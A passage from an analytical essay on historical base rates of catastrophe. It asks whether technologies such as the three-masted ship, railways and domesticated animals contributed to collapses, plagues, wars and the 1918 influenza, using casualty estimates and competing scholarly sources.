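With a time window of a century, the regional count is zero of 24 technologies under direct attribution and two (about 8 percent) under contributing attribution. A ten-year window would exclude all three collapses, although the Aztec state alone fell in about two years. Readers who accept Drews's theory and think steel decided the Spanish conquest would count two technologies under direct attribution as well.

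These three cases are not a complete list. Morris also mentions the Classic Maya and the Indus Valley civilization, which disintegrated after 1900 BC, but says too little is known about either to specify the role of disease. The role of technology must be at least as hard to establish. Examining more cases could raise the contributing count but not lower it. Taken literally, contributing attribution would also add the domestication of plants, since no state could have existed without farming, but a count that broad is little help in judging new technologies.

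The global count is zero of 24 under both kinds of attribution. A global collapse, unlike extinction, would leave survivors to record it, so missing observers do not bias this count. But the zero is hard to interpret, because such a collapse could hardly have happened for most of history.

### Why the countable period is short

The historian David Christian, whom Beckstead interviewed, divides the past into four "world zones" that had little contact with one another: Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific. A war or a broken trade route in one zone could not bring down states in another. Connections were patchy even within Afro-Eurasia, where, according to Morris, the Black Death devastated China, the Middle East and Europe but barely touched Japan, India, Southeast Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Without a common cause such as a supervolcano, a worldwide collapse before about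 1500 would have required several unrelated collapses at once.

The countable period is therefore about 500 years, and arguably much less. Ships connected the zones in the 16th century, but most people still relied on local food and tools. If a global collapse requires countries to depend on one another for essentials, as the Bronze Age kingdoms did for tin, the period starts with the railways and steamships of the 19th century and is about 150 years long.

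The absence of a worldwide collapse so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a global collapse were 1 in 500 each year, the world would have had a 37 percent chance of getting through 500 years without one, and a 74 percent chance of getting through 150. A risk of that size, nearly one in five per century, would be alarming, and the record does not rule it out.

Separation also meant that societies elsewhere kept functioning after every regional collapse, a benefit that a connected world might lose. The Greeks relearned writing from the Phoenicians, and Assyria survived to rebuild trade and government in the Near East. People recovering from a global collapse would have no such neighbours, so the regional cases give some reason to expect recovery, but less than they first appear to.

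### Would civilization recover?

Beckstead's concern is with disasters short of extinction. Some people who care mainly about the distant future argue that humanity would eventually recover from anything that left enough survivors, so that preventing extinction matters far more than preventing other disasters. Beckstead disagrees. He compares events that kill hundreds of millions of people with events that kill everyone, and reasons as follows:

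1. For almost every risk, an event that kills hundreds of millions is much more likely than extinction. AI is the possible exception.
2. Civilization might not fully recover from such an event, although he guesses that recovery is significantly more likely than not.
3. The danger these events pose to humanity's long-run potential is their probability multiplied by the chance of no full recovery.
4. That product is in roughly the same range as the danger from extinction.

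Suppose, for illustration, that lesser disasters are 50 times as likely as extinction. Then even if civilization failed to recover from only one in 50 of them, they would be as dangerous to the long-run future as extinction.

His case for a meaningful chance of failure rests mostly on how little is known. The scientific and economic progress of the past few centuries has no parallel, and scholars disagree about what caused it. No comparable disaster has struck since it began; the world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed about 5 percent of humanity or less. He compares the situation to tending a sapling without understanding how saplings grow. If it lost 40 percent of its branches, the person tending it could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

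He also suggests ways progress might end. Science depends on skills that researchers pass on in person, and a disaster that hit the main centres of research could break the chain. During a long stall, people might use up the easily reached fossil fuels, or an authoritarian government might become permanent. He considers whether a disaster might instead make people more careful, but doubts that this would help much, because the influenza of 1918 spurred preparation for pandemics and did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

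The economist Matt Clancy takes a more optimistic view in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). He used forecasts from a tournament on existential risk to estimate how likely the world was to change so much that past trends would no longer be a guide. Some participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. From their answers, he derived a 3.65 percent chance that, by 2100, humanity would go extinct from a cause other than an engineered pandemic or AI would transform the economy. Adding disasters that kill a tenth of humanity raised the figure to 11 percent. Clancy thinks the higher figure is probably too high because he suspects, without offering evidence, that a loss of 10 percent would not permanently change humanity's course.

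Clancy and Beckstead are discussing disasters of similar size, and they may disagree less than they seem to, since both expect recovery in most cases. Beckstead's argument would hold even if civilization recovered 19 times out of 20, provided that such disasters are at least 20 times as likely as extinction. The main question is whether the chance of permanent damage is a few percent or close to zero, and a guess that recovery is probable does not settle that.

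The Black Death is the best historical test, since it killed well over a tenth of the people in the regions it reached. Morris observes that there are now about 17 times as many people as in 1346, living roughly twice as long. This supports Clancy's view, though Beckstead replies that the plague came before rapid progress began and so had less to disrupt. The recovery was also uneven. Stuart Borsch, whom Morris cites, found that Egypt went into a long decline after 1350 while England did not. This suggests that recovery depends on institutions as well as on the number of survivors, and more such comparisons would show which institutions matter.

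Historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was inevitable, which bears on whether survivors of a collapse would industrialize again. Christian told Beckstead that the eventual use of fossil fuels was essentially inevitable for a species that passes on so much knowledge, though he cautioned that many historians distrust such claims. Joel Mokyr, the economic historian who questioned the list of 24, told Beckstead that the Industrial Revolution required an unusual scientific culture, without which nobody would have developed computers or antibiotics. Farming, cities and states arose independently in the Americas, so survivors would probably get that far again. But industry arose only once before spreading everywhere, so the record cannot show whether it would have arisen a second time.

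Researchers could also estimate how much coal and oil would remain within reach of people with simple tools, and how many countries could keep making fertiliser, medicines and electrical equipment after losing a tenth of their workers and most of their imports. They could study how fast scientific fields recovered after war or emigration removed many of their leading researchers. If fields recovered within a few years even after severe losses, Beckstead's worry about skills no longer being passed on would look much weaker.

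## The death of a tenth of humanity: plague and the epidemics of the Americas

The threshold of a tenth of humanity comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016). Its definition covers events or processes that would kill about one person in ten worldwide "or have a comparable impact", as quoted by Gizmodo. It sets no time window, and the word "processes" suggests that a slow disaster could qualify. It also gives no way to measure a comparable impact, so the counts below use deaths alone.

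To explain the choice of a tenth, Sebastian Farquhar, who directed one of the two organisations that released the report, pointed out in HuffPost that disasters of this size have happened before and could happen again. He thought the Black Death of the 14th century and the Plague of Justinian in the 6th may each have killed nearly one in six people on Earth. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) used the same threshold and noted that the present generation has never experienced such a disaster directly.

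In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) use 10 percent to mark a loss that has a precedent and 25 percent to mark one that has none, and admit that both figures are partly arbitrary. They call a loss of a tenth "decimation" and reserve "catastrophic" for the higher figure. They also require that the deaths fall within "years or decades" and that the event severely disrupt critical global systems such as the food supply. Read strictly, the second condition would exclude every event before modern times, because no such systems existed.

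Others have used shorter time windows. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, lists disasters that lasted less than ten years, and a forecasting tournament on existential risk used a five-year window.

If people chose the threshold because history contains losses that large, some past events will naturally pass it. This doesn't show that technology caused any of them, since a plague can kill a tenth of humanity without any technology causing it.

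### Four candidates

*Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), an article about the 2016 report, names only two events of this scale in the past two thousand years, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian. The epidemics in the Americas after 1492 and the Mongol conquests of the 13th century had similar death tolls but lasted for generations.

| Event | World population at the time | A tenth | Low estimate of deaths | High estimate of deaths |
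|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 450 million | 45 million | 23 million (5%) | 200 million (44%) |
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | 253 million | 25 million | 5.6 million (2%) | 100 million (40%) |
| Americas, 1492–1600 | 500 million | 50 million | 27 million (5%) | 70 million (14%) |
| Mongol conquests, 1206–1279 | 400 million | 40 million | 20 million (5%) | 60 million (15%) |

All four events pass on the high estimate and fail on the low one, so the count depends on which estimates are credible.

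### The Black Death

Plague killed between a quarter and two-thirds of all Europeans from 1346 to 1353. Estimates of its worldwide toll vary much more. The highest share in circulation, 44 percent, comes from dividing 200 million deaths by a world population of 450 million. ScienceAlert describes the same 200 million as about 20 percent of humanity, which would require a population of one billion, more than twice the real number. Steinhardt divides 122 million deaths by 450 million and gets 27 percent.

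Few records survive from the Middle East and almost none from Asia, so a worldwide total has to be built up region by region. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, does this in three steps:

1. About a third of Europeans died, which was 5.5 percent of the world's population.
2. If the Middle East and North Africa lost a third of their people, as one expert estimates for Syria and Egypt, that adds 1.5 percent.
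3. If China lost people at half the European rate, that adds 3 percent.

The total is 10 percent. An earlier review by Luke Muehlhauser, which Fabiano cites, arrived at 5 to 15 percent.

The third step is the weakest, because Fabiano had to assume a death rate for China. The historian James Belich (2022), in *Why Europe?*, reports that recent research suggests the plague seems to have been largely confined to Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, though Morris counts China among the places it devastated. Removing China from Fabiano's sum leaves 7 percent.

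Belich also thinks that the plague killed about half the people in the regions it reached, while the standard estimates are a quarter to a third. He does not convert this into a share of humanity, but applying his death rate to Fabiano's first two regions gives 10.5 percent. A moderate death rate over a wide area and a very high one over a smaller area therefore give almost the same total. If the plague did miss China, it killed a tenth of humanity only if it killed at least 48 percent of the people in the regions it reached, which is more than the standard estimates.

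Steinhardt's figure of 122 million looks too high on either view. By Fabiano's shares, about 95 million people lived in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Even if all of them had died, reaching 122 million would have required another 27 million deaths elsewhere.

The Black Death probably passes the threshold, but narrowly. A ten-year window includes the whole epidemic, but a five-year window would leave out some deaths at either end, which could bring the total below the threshold. A longer window makes the case much stronger because the plague kept coming back. Belich counts 16 further strikes by the 1520s and cites estimates that England's population fell by 60 percent between the Black Death and 1450.

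No technology killed these people directly, so the direct count is zero. There is a strong case that trade and transport contributed. Belich calls pandemics "a joint venture between natural accidents and human connectivity". He argues that black rats carried the disease, and that on their own they would have spread it only about 20 kilometres a year, or some 140 kilometres over the whole epidemic. Plague can also pass between people through spit, but only over about two metres, and this form kills within a day or so. He concludes that infected rats must have travelled long distances in cargoes of grain.

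Some researchers suspect that human fleas and lice spread the plague more than rats did. That would make grain less important, but the disease would still have needed travellers to carry it from port to port. Steinhardt emphasises the climate, which may have driven infected rodents out of the mountains of Asia and caused famines that weakened Europeans before the plague arrived. In an older theory, which he says is no longer the leading one, Mongol armies spread the disease by throwing diseased corpses into cities. These causes could all have acted together. A change in climate might explain why the plague started when it did, but not how it crossed the Mediterranean within a year or so.

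However, the Black Death travelled on galleys and sailing ships simpler than the three-masted ship, which is the only ship among the 24 technologies. Belich dates the first ships with a third mast to about 1409 and the fully developed type to about 1430. Grain cargoes depended on the domestication of plants, but that link is as broad as the one between farming and the regional collapses, which the earlier count left out. The Black Death therefore adds nothing to the contributing count, unless the three-masted ship stands for cargo ships in general.

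Belich thinks the influence ran mainly in the other direction, from the plague to ship design. The plague left Europe short of labour but with as many ships as before, so shipowners outside the navies gave up galleys, which needed large crews of rowers, and built bigger sailing ships with fewer sailors per ton of cargo. He thinks this shortage hastened the development of the three-masted ship, which could sail in almost any sea and season. If he is right, the Black Death helped produce the technology that most plausibly contributed to the next disaster of this size.

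### The Plague of Justinian

The same disease appeared in the Egyptian port of Pelusium in 541, reached Constantinople a year later and returned in waves until about 750. Historians disagree about whether this pandemic was one of the worst disasters in history or a minor one.

High estimates would put the Plague of Justinian's death toll above a tenth of humanity. *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* gives 25 to 33 million deaths in two years, or 13 to 17 percent of humanity. Those shares imply a world population of a little over 190 million, but Fabiano uses 253 million for the year 500, which would lower them to 10 to 13 percent. Steinhardt gets 15 percent by dividing 39 million deaths by a population of 261 million. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* gives 15 to 100 million deaths and about 19 percent.

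The population of the affected regions makes these figures hard to believe. Fabiano estimates that 54 million people lived in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East around 500. To kill a tenth of humanity, the plague would have had to kill nearly half of them. The top estimate of 100 million deaths is almost twice that population.

Estimates of deaths in the Eastern Roman Empire, where the evidence is best, point to a much lower total. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* summarises the work of Muehlhauser, who applied Constantinople's estimated death rate of 20 percent to the whole empire for the years 541 to 544. This gives 5.6 million deaths, or 2.2 percent of a world population of 253 million. Other scholars put the death rate at 33 to 50 percent for the longer period from 541 to 600. In an empire of 28 million people, the size Muehlhauser's figures imply, that would be 9 to 14 million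 deaths, or about 4 to 6 percent of humanity. Deaths outside the empire would add to the total, but the records there are even poorer.

Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague*, go further and question whether the plague caused mass death at all. They looked for traces of mass death in evidence ranging from inscriptions to pollen in lake mud. If the plague had killed half the people of a region, farmers would have abandoned fields and the pollen should show it. They found continuity instead. Such evidence is indirect and might not show a sharp loss followed by a quick recovery, but it could hardly fail to show the deaths of half the population across the Mediterranean.

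Sources also disagree about the time window. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* reports the range of 15 to 100 million as deaths over a few years, but other writers give the same range for the full two centuries of the pandemic. A long window makes it unclear which population to divide by. Fabiano assumes for the sake of argument that the plague raged at full force until 750 and killed 200 million people. He divides this by the 4.5 billion people born in that time, which gives 4.4 percent. Dividing by the 253 million people alive around the start would give 79 percent. The 2016 definition refers to the world's population, which most naturally means the number of people alive when the disaster began. This is also the usual choice for short epidemics, so the table above uses it throughout.

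By either method, the Plague of Justinian probably did not kill a tenth of humanity. In Fabiano's worst case, a fifth of the world's people were exposed and a fifth of those died, which comes to 4 percent. Accepting the high estimates would not change the count of technologies, because the disease spread around the Mediterranean in the cargo and crews of ancient ships, which are not on the list.

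### The Americas after 1492

People in the Americas had no previous exposure to smallpox, measles and many other diseases that had circulated in Europe for centuries. After 1492, epidemics struck repeatedly and often reached communities before the Europeans did. The losses were enormous, but estimates of their size depend on how many people lived there before the epidemics, and nobody counted them. The first comprehensive census of Mexico dates from 1568, almost fifty years after the Spanish arrived.

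Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, statistically combined 119 published population estimates for seven regions. Those estimates are based on army sizes, tribute payments, baptism records, ruined houses and farmland area, all of which require assumptions to convert into numbers of people. The estimates for Mexico alone range from under 3 million to over 52 million. The team's central estimate is that the Americas had 60.5 million people before contact and about 6.1 million in 1600, a loss of 90 percent.

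The population of the Americas fell by 54.4 million, or 10.9 percent of a world population of about 500 million. Most estimates of world population already include some figure for the Americas. If that figure was 41 million, as in some older datasets, the world total should rise by about 20 million to match the higher estimate used here. The share is then 10.5 percent, still above a tenth.

Lower estimates of the death toll fall short of a tenth of humanity. Koch and colleagues compare their result with two older datasets that start from about 41 million people and have losses of 65 and 76 percent. Those losses are 27 million and 31 million deaths, or 5 and 6 percent of humanity. The middle half of Koch and colleagues' own results ranges from 40 million deaths, or 8 percent, to 70 million, or 14 percent. If fewer than 50 million people lived in the Americas, even the death of all of them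 would not have reached a tenth of humanity.

The fall in population differs from the death toll because it counts children the dead would have had as losses and leaves out people who were born after 1492 and died in a later epidemic. The first error overstates the deaths and the second understates them. Nobody knows which is larger, so the 54 million is best treated as a rough figure for the deaths.

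Koch, Brierley and colleagues titled their article for general readers *European colonisation of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population*. The World, a radio programme, called these deaths the largest loss of life in history relative to world population. That is possible if the Black Death killed 10 percent and the American epidemics 11, but the margin is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The comparison also covers different lengths of time, a century for the American epidemics and seven years for the Black Death.

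#### How long the dying took

The epidemics of the Americas killed a tenth of humanity only if deaths are counted over a long period. The two worst on Steinhardt's list for the region are the smallpox epidemic that struck Mexico in 1520 and the 1545 epidemic of a disease the Aztecs called cocoliztli. Smallpox killed about 6 million of the world's 506 million people, or a little over 1 percent. Cocoliztli killed about 9 million of 509 million, or just under 2 percent. Even combined, the two epidemics, which were 25 years apart, fall well short of a tenth.

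These two epidemics struck only one part of the Americas, so they don't show how fast the whole population could have fallen. Suppose it shrank at a steady rate and lost 90 percent in a hundred years.

| Time window, starting in 1492 | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 million | 1.3% |
| 10 years | 12 million | 2.5% |
| 50 years | 41 million | 8% |
| 76 years | 50 million | 10% |
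| 100 years | 54 million | 11% |

On these assumptions, the epidemics meet the threshold only if deaths are counted over about 76 years or more. The real deaths came in bursts, so some decades were worse than the table suggests. But for a tenth of humanity to die within ten years, five in every six people in the Americas would have had to die in that time, and the epidemics did not reach many regions until much later.

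With a century-long window, epidemics that people at the time experienced as separate events count as one. Someone born in Mexico in 1515 could have lived through both of the epidemics on Steinhardt's list. But the epidemics had a common origin and hit a population that had no time to recover between them. Most historians treat the depopulation as a single process, and the 2016 definition allows for processes. Dividing the deaths by the number of people born during the century, as Fabiano does for the Plague of Justinian, would lower the share to around 2 percent.

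#### Ships and livestock

Koch and colleagues attribute the loss to epidemics, and Steinhardt agrees that most of the deaths came from disease, so no technology counts under direct attribution. War, forced labour and hunger also killed people, and historians disagree about how many, but iron weapons would have had to kill nearly all of the 54 million to pass the threshold on their own. Smallpox usually killed 20 to 35 percent of the people it infected in pre-industrial societies, so a single epidemic could not have caused a loss of 90 percent. It took many epidemics, and colonial rule probably made each of them deadlier by destroying food supplies and overworking the survivors.

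The three-masted sailing ship is a much stronger candidate for a contributing cause, because without regular crossings the diseases would have had few chances to arrive. Smallpox runs its course in a few weeks, so on a long voyage with a small crew, everyone aboard might recover or die before the ship arrived. The disease did not reach the Caribbean until about 1518, a quarter of a century after Columbus, which suggests that a few voyages were not enough. Norse sailors had reached Newfoundland in single-masted ships about five hundred years earlier, and no known epidemic followed.

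The epidemics depended on large numbers of people crossing the ocean year after year, which older ships could not have managed. Europeans might have reached the Americas without Columbus. Belich describes northern fishermen who went further into the Atlantic for cod from the 1390s, and thinks that by the middle of the 15th century Europeans were on their way to the Americas from three directions. But those voyages also depended on better ships.

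Livestock may have contributed too, though the case is weaker. McNeil (2000), in *Biological Exchange and Biological Invasion in World History*, describes how domestication led people to move animals, plants and their diseases across Africa and Eurasia for thousands of years, which destroyed societies that could not adapt to the new diseases. The Americas were outside that exchange and had few domesticated animals. The popular explanation for the one-sided epidemics, that Europe's deadliest diseases began in farm animals, is probably true of measles, which seems to descend from a cattle virus. The origin of smallpox is less clear, and lice spread typhus without livestock. Epidemics would probably have devastated the Americas even if nobody had ever kept cattle.

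### The Mongol conquests

Between 1206 and 1279, Mongol armies conquered most of the land between Korea and Hungary. Popular histories often put the death toll at about 40 million, within a range of 20 to 60 million. The world had roughly 400 million people, so 40 million deaths would be about a tenth of humanity, and the range would be 5 to 15 percent.

The common figure is doubtful. The higher estimates rely heavily on Chinese household registers, which list about half as many people late in the 13th century as before the invasions. The Mongol wars killed a great many people in China, but they also wrecked the offices that kept the registers. Refugees moved away, and officials did not list people who hid from the tax collector or became dependants of local lords. Historians therefore doubt that deaths account for the whole difference. The lower half of the range seems more likely, and the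 conquests probably fall below the threshold.

The epidemics of the Americas certainly fall short of a tenth of humanity if the deaths must occur within a short window. Spread evenly over 73 years, 40 million deaths come to about 5.5 million in a decade, or 1.4 percent of humanity. Steinhardt's list of disasters that lasted less than ten years omits the conquests.

If the Mongol conquests did kill a tenth of humanity, they would add the domestication of animals to the count of contributing technologies. The armies owed their speed and range to horses, and every soldier brought spare mounts. No army on foot could have fought in China, Persia and Hungary within one generation. The case for counting domestication is therefore stronger here than in the Americas. Iron weapons would count as a direct cause only if they killed a tenth of humanity by themselves. If hunger and disease caused even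 a tenth of the 40 million deaths, weapons killed at most 36 million people, or 9 percent of humanity.

#### An older candidate

Fabiano discusses a much earlier loss that farming may have contributed to. Several genetic studies indicate that the number of men who passed on their genes fell by 60 to 80 percent sometime between 10,000 and 7,000 BC, which would mean that the whole reproducing population fell by 20 to 25 percent. Researchers have tentatively suggested that constant war among early settlements caused the fall, and Fabiano notes that it began in each region at about the time intensive farming did. If the suggestion is right, the domestication of plants contributed to a larger proportional loss than the Black Death.

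But the genes show only who had descendants. A society in which a few powerful men fathered most of the children would leave a similar pattern with far fewer deaths, and Fabiano accepts that such competition for partners may have mattered as much as war. The loss also lasted for up to 3,000 years, so even a window of a century would exclude it.

### The count

| Time window | Events that pass | Direct attribution | Contributing attribution |
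|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Possibly the Black Death | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 10 years | Probably the Black Death | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 100 years | Probably the Black Death and the American epidemics, possibly the Mongol conquests | 0 of 24 | 1 or 2 of 24 |

The three-masted sailing ship is the one technology counted as contributing to the death of a tenth of humanity, and the domestication of animals is a possible second. Domestication counts only if the Mongol conquests killed at least 40 million people or livestock diseases were essential to the losses in the Americas. One technology is about 4 percent of the list, and two are about 8 percent. Even the ship is uncertain, because it counts only if the Americas had well over 50 million people before 1492.

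Among the events since 1600 on Steinhardt's list, the Second World War killed the largest share of the world's population, about 3 percent (70 million of 2.27 billion people). None of the 14 technologies from the steam engine onwards has therefore contributed to a catastrophe at the 10 percent threshold, even with a window of a century. The two technologies that are counted as contributing are much older, and both did their damage mainly by moving people and diseases to places they had not reached before.

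Steinhardt estimates that disasters of this size occur at a rate of about 0.2 percent a year. He writes that no technology in history has caused a catastrophe, even by his lower threshold of 1 percent of humanity dying within ten years. The claim is defensible under direct attribution, because he classifies every event on his list as an epidemic, a famine or a war. It fails under contributing attribution, because his list includes the smallpox that came to Mexico by ship and killed about 6 million people there, enough to pass the lower threshold.

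## Ten million deaths: wars, pandemics and slow harms

The threshold of ten million deaths began as an example in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). Bostrom and Ćirković wrote that "global catastrophic risk" had no sharp definition, and used it loosely for risks that might seriously damage human well-being across the world. They did not count an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars as a global catastrophe, but they did count an influenza pandemic that killed ten million people or cost 10 trillion dollars, even if it spared some region entirely. They left the range between those figures vague and saw no need yet for a precise cut-off.

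They were therefore sure that ten million deaths would count, but a war that killed three million might count too. Later writers dropped this uncertain range. Baum (2009), in his review of the book, describes global catastrophes as events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage "or more", which turns a clear case into a minimum. The counts below also use a minimum because it is easier to apply, but the original definition could support almost any threshold above 10,000 deaths.

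A much lower threshold would include technological accidents. The Banqiao dam in China collapsed in 1975 and killed somewhere between 26,000 and 240,000 people, many of them through the hunger and disease that followed. It is probably the deadliest structural failure on record, yet it killed less than a fortieth of ten million people. Steinhardt considered technological disasters for his *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, but found that they all killed far fewer people than the wars, famines and epidemics on his list.

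The dollar figure has had less influence. Both 2008 examples use a ratio of a million dollars per death, but a deep financial crisis could cost 10 trillion dollars while killing few people. The counts here use only deaths.

### A fixed number in a growing population

Ten million people were about 2.5 percent of humanity in 1350, after the first years of the Black Death, 0.55 percent in 1918, and 0.12 percent today. Recent disasters therefore reach the ten-million-death threshold much more easily than old ones. A disaster today can reach it by killing a share of humanity about one-twentieth as large as in 1350.

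By the same conversion, a disaster that killed 0.12 percent of humanity in 1350 would have killed about 480,000 people. Medieval chroniclers rarely gave reliable totals, so many disasters of that size must have left no usable record.

Steinhardt's lowest threshold is the death of 0.1 percent of the world's population, which is close to ten million people today. He found 85 events that passed it, or 84 if the Taiping war, which he lists as both a war and a famine, is counted once. The 85 are 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. Disasters on the list seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, but he thinks that much of this increase comes from better records.

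A good argument for a fixed threshold is that ten million deaths are as great a loss of life in a large population as in a small one. There is also a good case for a proportional threshold, because a society's ability to feed itself and keep its institutions running depends more on the share of people it loses than on the number. The choice also affects predictions of future disasters from past ones. If each person's risk of dying in a disaster stayed the same while the population grew, disasters that kill ten million people would become more frequent, but those that kill a tenth of humanity would not.

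### Six events since 1850

Bostrom and Ćirković give what they call a very partial list of disasters that killed more than ten million people. It includes a rebellion in 8th-century China, the famines in British India, Stalin's rule and the American epidemics, and they add that the Belgian Congo perhaps belongs on it. Wars make up much of the list, although they acknowledge that their book covers conventional war only in passing.

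The six events below are the best test of modern technology, because industry existed somewhere in the world during all of them.

| Event | Low estimate of deaths | High estimate of deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiping war, 1850–1864 | 20 million | 30 million | 1.7–2.5% |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 million | 65 million | 0.8–3.6% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17.4 million | 100 million | 1–5.4% |
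| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 40 million | 85 million | 1.8–3.7% |
| Famine in China, 1959–1961 | 15 million | 45 million | 0.5–1.5% |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | 7.0 million | 22.1 million | 0.1–0.3% |

Only COVID-19 fails on its low estimate. At this threshold, the dispute is therefore mostly about which technologies made the events so deadly.

A listed technology counts as contributing to an event if the death toll would probably have stayed below ten million without it. The larger the toll, the less likely it is that removing any single technology would have kept it below ten million, so the worst events can have the fewest technologies counted as contributing.

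#### The Taiping war

The Taiping war was a civil war between China's Qing dynasty and a religious movement whose leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. Historians usually put the death toll at 20 to 30 million, and some estimate far more. The estimates depend heavily on population registers, which have the same weakness as those from the Mongol conquests. Steinhardt notes that many of the deaths came from drought, famine and disease.

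None of the 24 technologies was decisive in making the Taiping war so deadly. China had no railway until 1876. Hired British steamers carried a government army down the Yangzi to Shanghai in 1862, but by then the war had lasted more than a decade and ruined much of the region. The Taiping case shows that a large agrarian country could lose 20 million people in a war without industrial transport or weapons.

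#### The two world wars

The table's high figure for the First World War comes from Beckstead, who gives a range of 15 to 65 million deaths. The upper end presumably includes deaths from influenza, since adding 50 million of them to the lower end gives 65 million. Most historians estimate that the war itself killed 15 to 22 million people, including 9 to 11 million soldiers.

Of the technologies that may have contributed to the First World War's death toll, railways are the strongest candidate. Before railways, an army in the field soon ate everything within reach of its carts and had to keep moving. Trains could bring food, shells and replacements to millions of men in the same trenches for four years. The wars against Napoleon, fought with horses, carts and sailing ships, killed perhaps 3.5 to 6 million people in twelve years. A general European war without trains might well have stayed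 under ten million deaths too, especially since the First World War passed that threshold by only 5 to 12 million. Counting railways as a contributor also means counting the steam engines that pulled the trains.

The case for counting mass production is weaker. British factories made about half a million shells in 1914 and more than 70 million in 1917, and artillery probably killed more than half of the soldiers who died in battle. Without that supply, armies would have had to stop firing, as several nearly did in 1915. Subtracting five million artillery deaths from the low estimate of 15 million total deaths leaves almost exactly ten million, so mass production counts on that estimate but is doubtful on higher ones.

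The Second World War killed at least 40 million people. Bringing the toll below ten million would mean preventing more than three-quarters of those deaths, and no single technology accounts for that many. Bombing from the air killed perhaps one to two million. Tanks and trucks made Germany's early victories possible, but the First World War had killed more than ten million people with few of either, and the German army of 1941 still relied largely on horses and trains. In China, probably more than ten million people died from fighting, massacre, flood and hunger, often far from any railway. The war would surely have been smaller without aircraft, engines or assembly lines, but removing any one of them would probably still have left more than ten million dead.

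That result depends on a strict reading of contributing attribution. Counting every technology that added millions of deaths would include the airplane, the internal combustion engine and the motor vehicle. The strict reading is better suited to a count of catastrophes because it includes only technologies that turned something smaller into a catastrophe.

Trains also carried Jews from across Europe to the extermination camps, and without trains the Nazis could not have murdered so many people so quickly in so few places. However, the Nazis shot around two million Jews near their homes, and the total of about six million Jews murdered is below the ten million threshold. These murders therefore do not determine whether the railway counts as having caused a disaster of that size.

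#### The 1918 influenza

Estimates of the death toll of the 1918 influenza rose and then fell. A calculation from the 1920s gave about 21.5 million, and a paper from 1991 gave 24.7 to 39.3 million. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the accounts*, proposed about 50 million and warned that the real toll might be twice that. Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the global mortality burden of the 1918 influenza pandemic*, put it at about 17.4 million.

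The low estimate rests on deaths from all causes. Spreeuwenberg and his colleagues compared the pandemic years with 1916, 1917, 1920 and 1921, using records from 13 countries and British India. Nivel, the Dutch research institute that employs them, explains the method in *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018). The researchers built high, medium and low scenarios by varying which surrounding years they treated as normal. They rejected the high scenario because it put too many deaths among infants and the old, while this influenza was known for killing young adults, and averaged the other two to get the final figure.

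Nivel argues that 100 million deaths in the 1918 pandemic would require many countries to have had higher death rates than India, which suffered terribly. This is a strong argument against the top of the range but a weaker one against 50 million, because countries that kept good records may have fared better than those that kept none.

India is the main point of dispute. Chandra and Kassens-Noor (2014), in *The evolution of pandemic influenza*, cite a range of 10 to 20 million deaths there, and a loss of 13.8 million people in the British-run provinces alone. If the 13.8 million figure were right, a world total of 17.4 million would leave fewer than four million deaths for everywhere else. Nivel replies that malaria and famine caused some of the Indian deaths. The death registers don't settle the dispute, because they show an excess of 6.8 million deaths from fevers (11.1 million against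 a ten-year average of 4.3 million), but many deaths were never registered.

According to the statistics website Our World in Data, world population was growing by about 13 million a year at the time, and 1918 was probably the last time it fell. The low estimate of 15 million deaths in 1918 only just supports that claim, because it exceeds annual growth by only about 2 million.

Transport technology helped spread the virus. *A year of terror and a century of reflection* explains that earlier pandemics mostly followed trade routes, but the war moved huge numbers of soldiers and civilians. Officials suspected that a troop ship bringing soldiers home from Europe carried the deadly autumn wave to Bombay. India's Sanitary Commissioner wrote that the railway "played a prominent part as was inevitable". In Nigeria, ships brought the disease to the ports, and railways and roads took it inland, according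 to *Estimating transportation role in pandemic diffusion in Nigeria*.

A slow epidemic can eventually infect as many people as a fast one, so faster spread does not necessarily mean more deaths. Chandra and Kassens-Noor offer some evidence that speed made this epidemic worse. They estimated weekly deaths in 213 Indian districts and found that the wave grew longer and less deadly as it moved away from Bombay. The Bombay Presidency lost 54.9 people per thousand, while the province around Calcutta, where the wave peaked about seven weeks later, lost 8.5.

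One explanation is that the virus evolved into a milder form as it spread. If so, slower transport would have given it more time to weaken before reaching most people. Other explanations don't involve transport. Calcutta had a longer and wetter monsoon, and humid air may hinder influenza. Its people may also have gained some immunity from the mild first wave, and its doctors had more warning.

Older ships would probably have slowed the disease more than older roads did. An influenza infection lasts about a week, so the disease could die out during a two-month sailing voyage, as smallpox could on the early Atlantic crossings. Pandemics did cross oceans under sail, but with only sailing ships and ox carts, fewer infected people would have arrived and armies could not have returned quickly.

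On the low estimate, the railway and the iron steamship count only if faster transport accounts for 43 percent of the deaths, which seems plausible. On the estimate of 50 million, it has to account for 80 percent, which is harder to believe. The railway would still count because of the First World War, but whether the iron steamship counts depends mostly on this pandemic.

#### The famine in China

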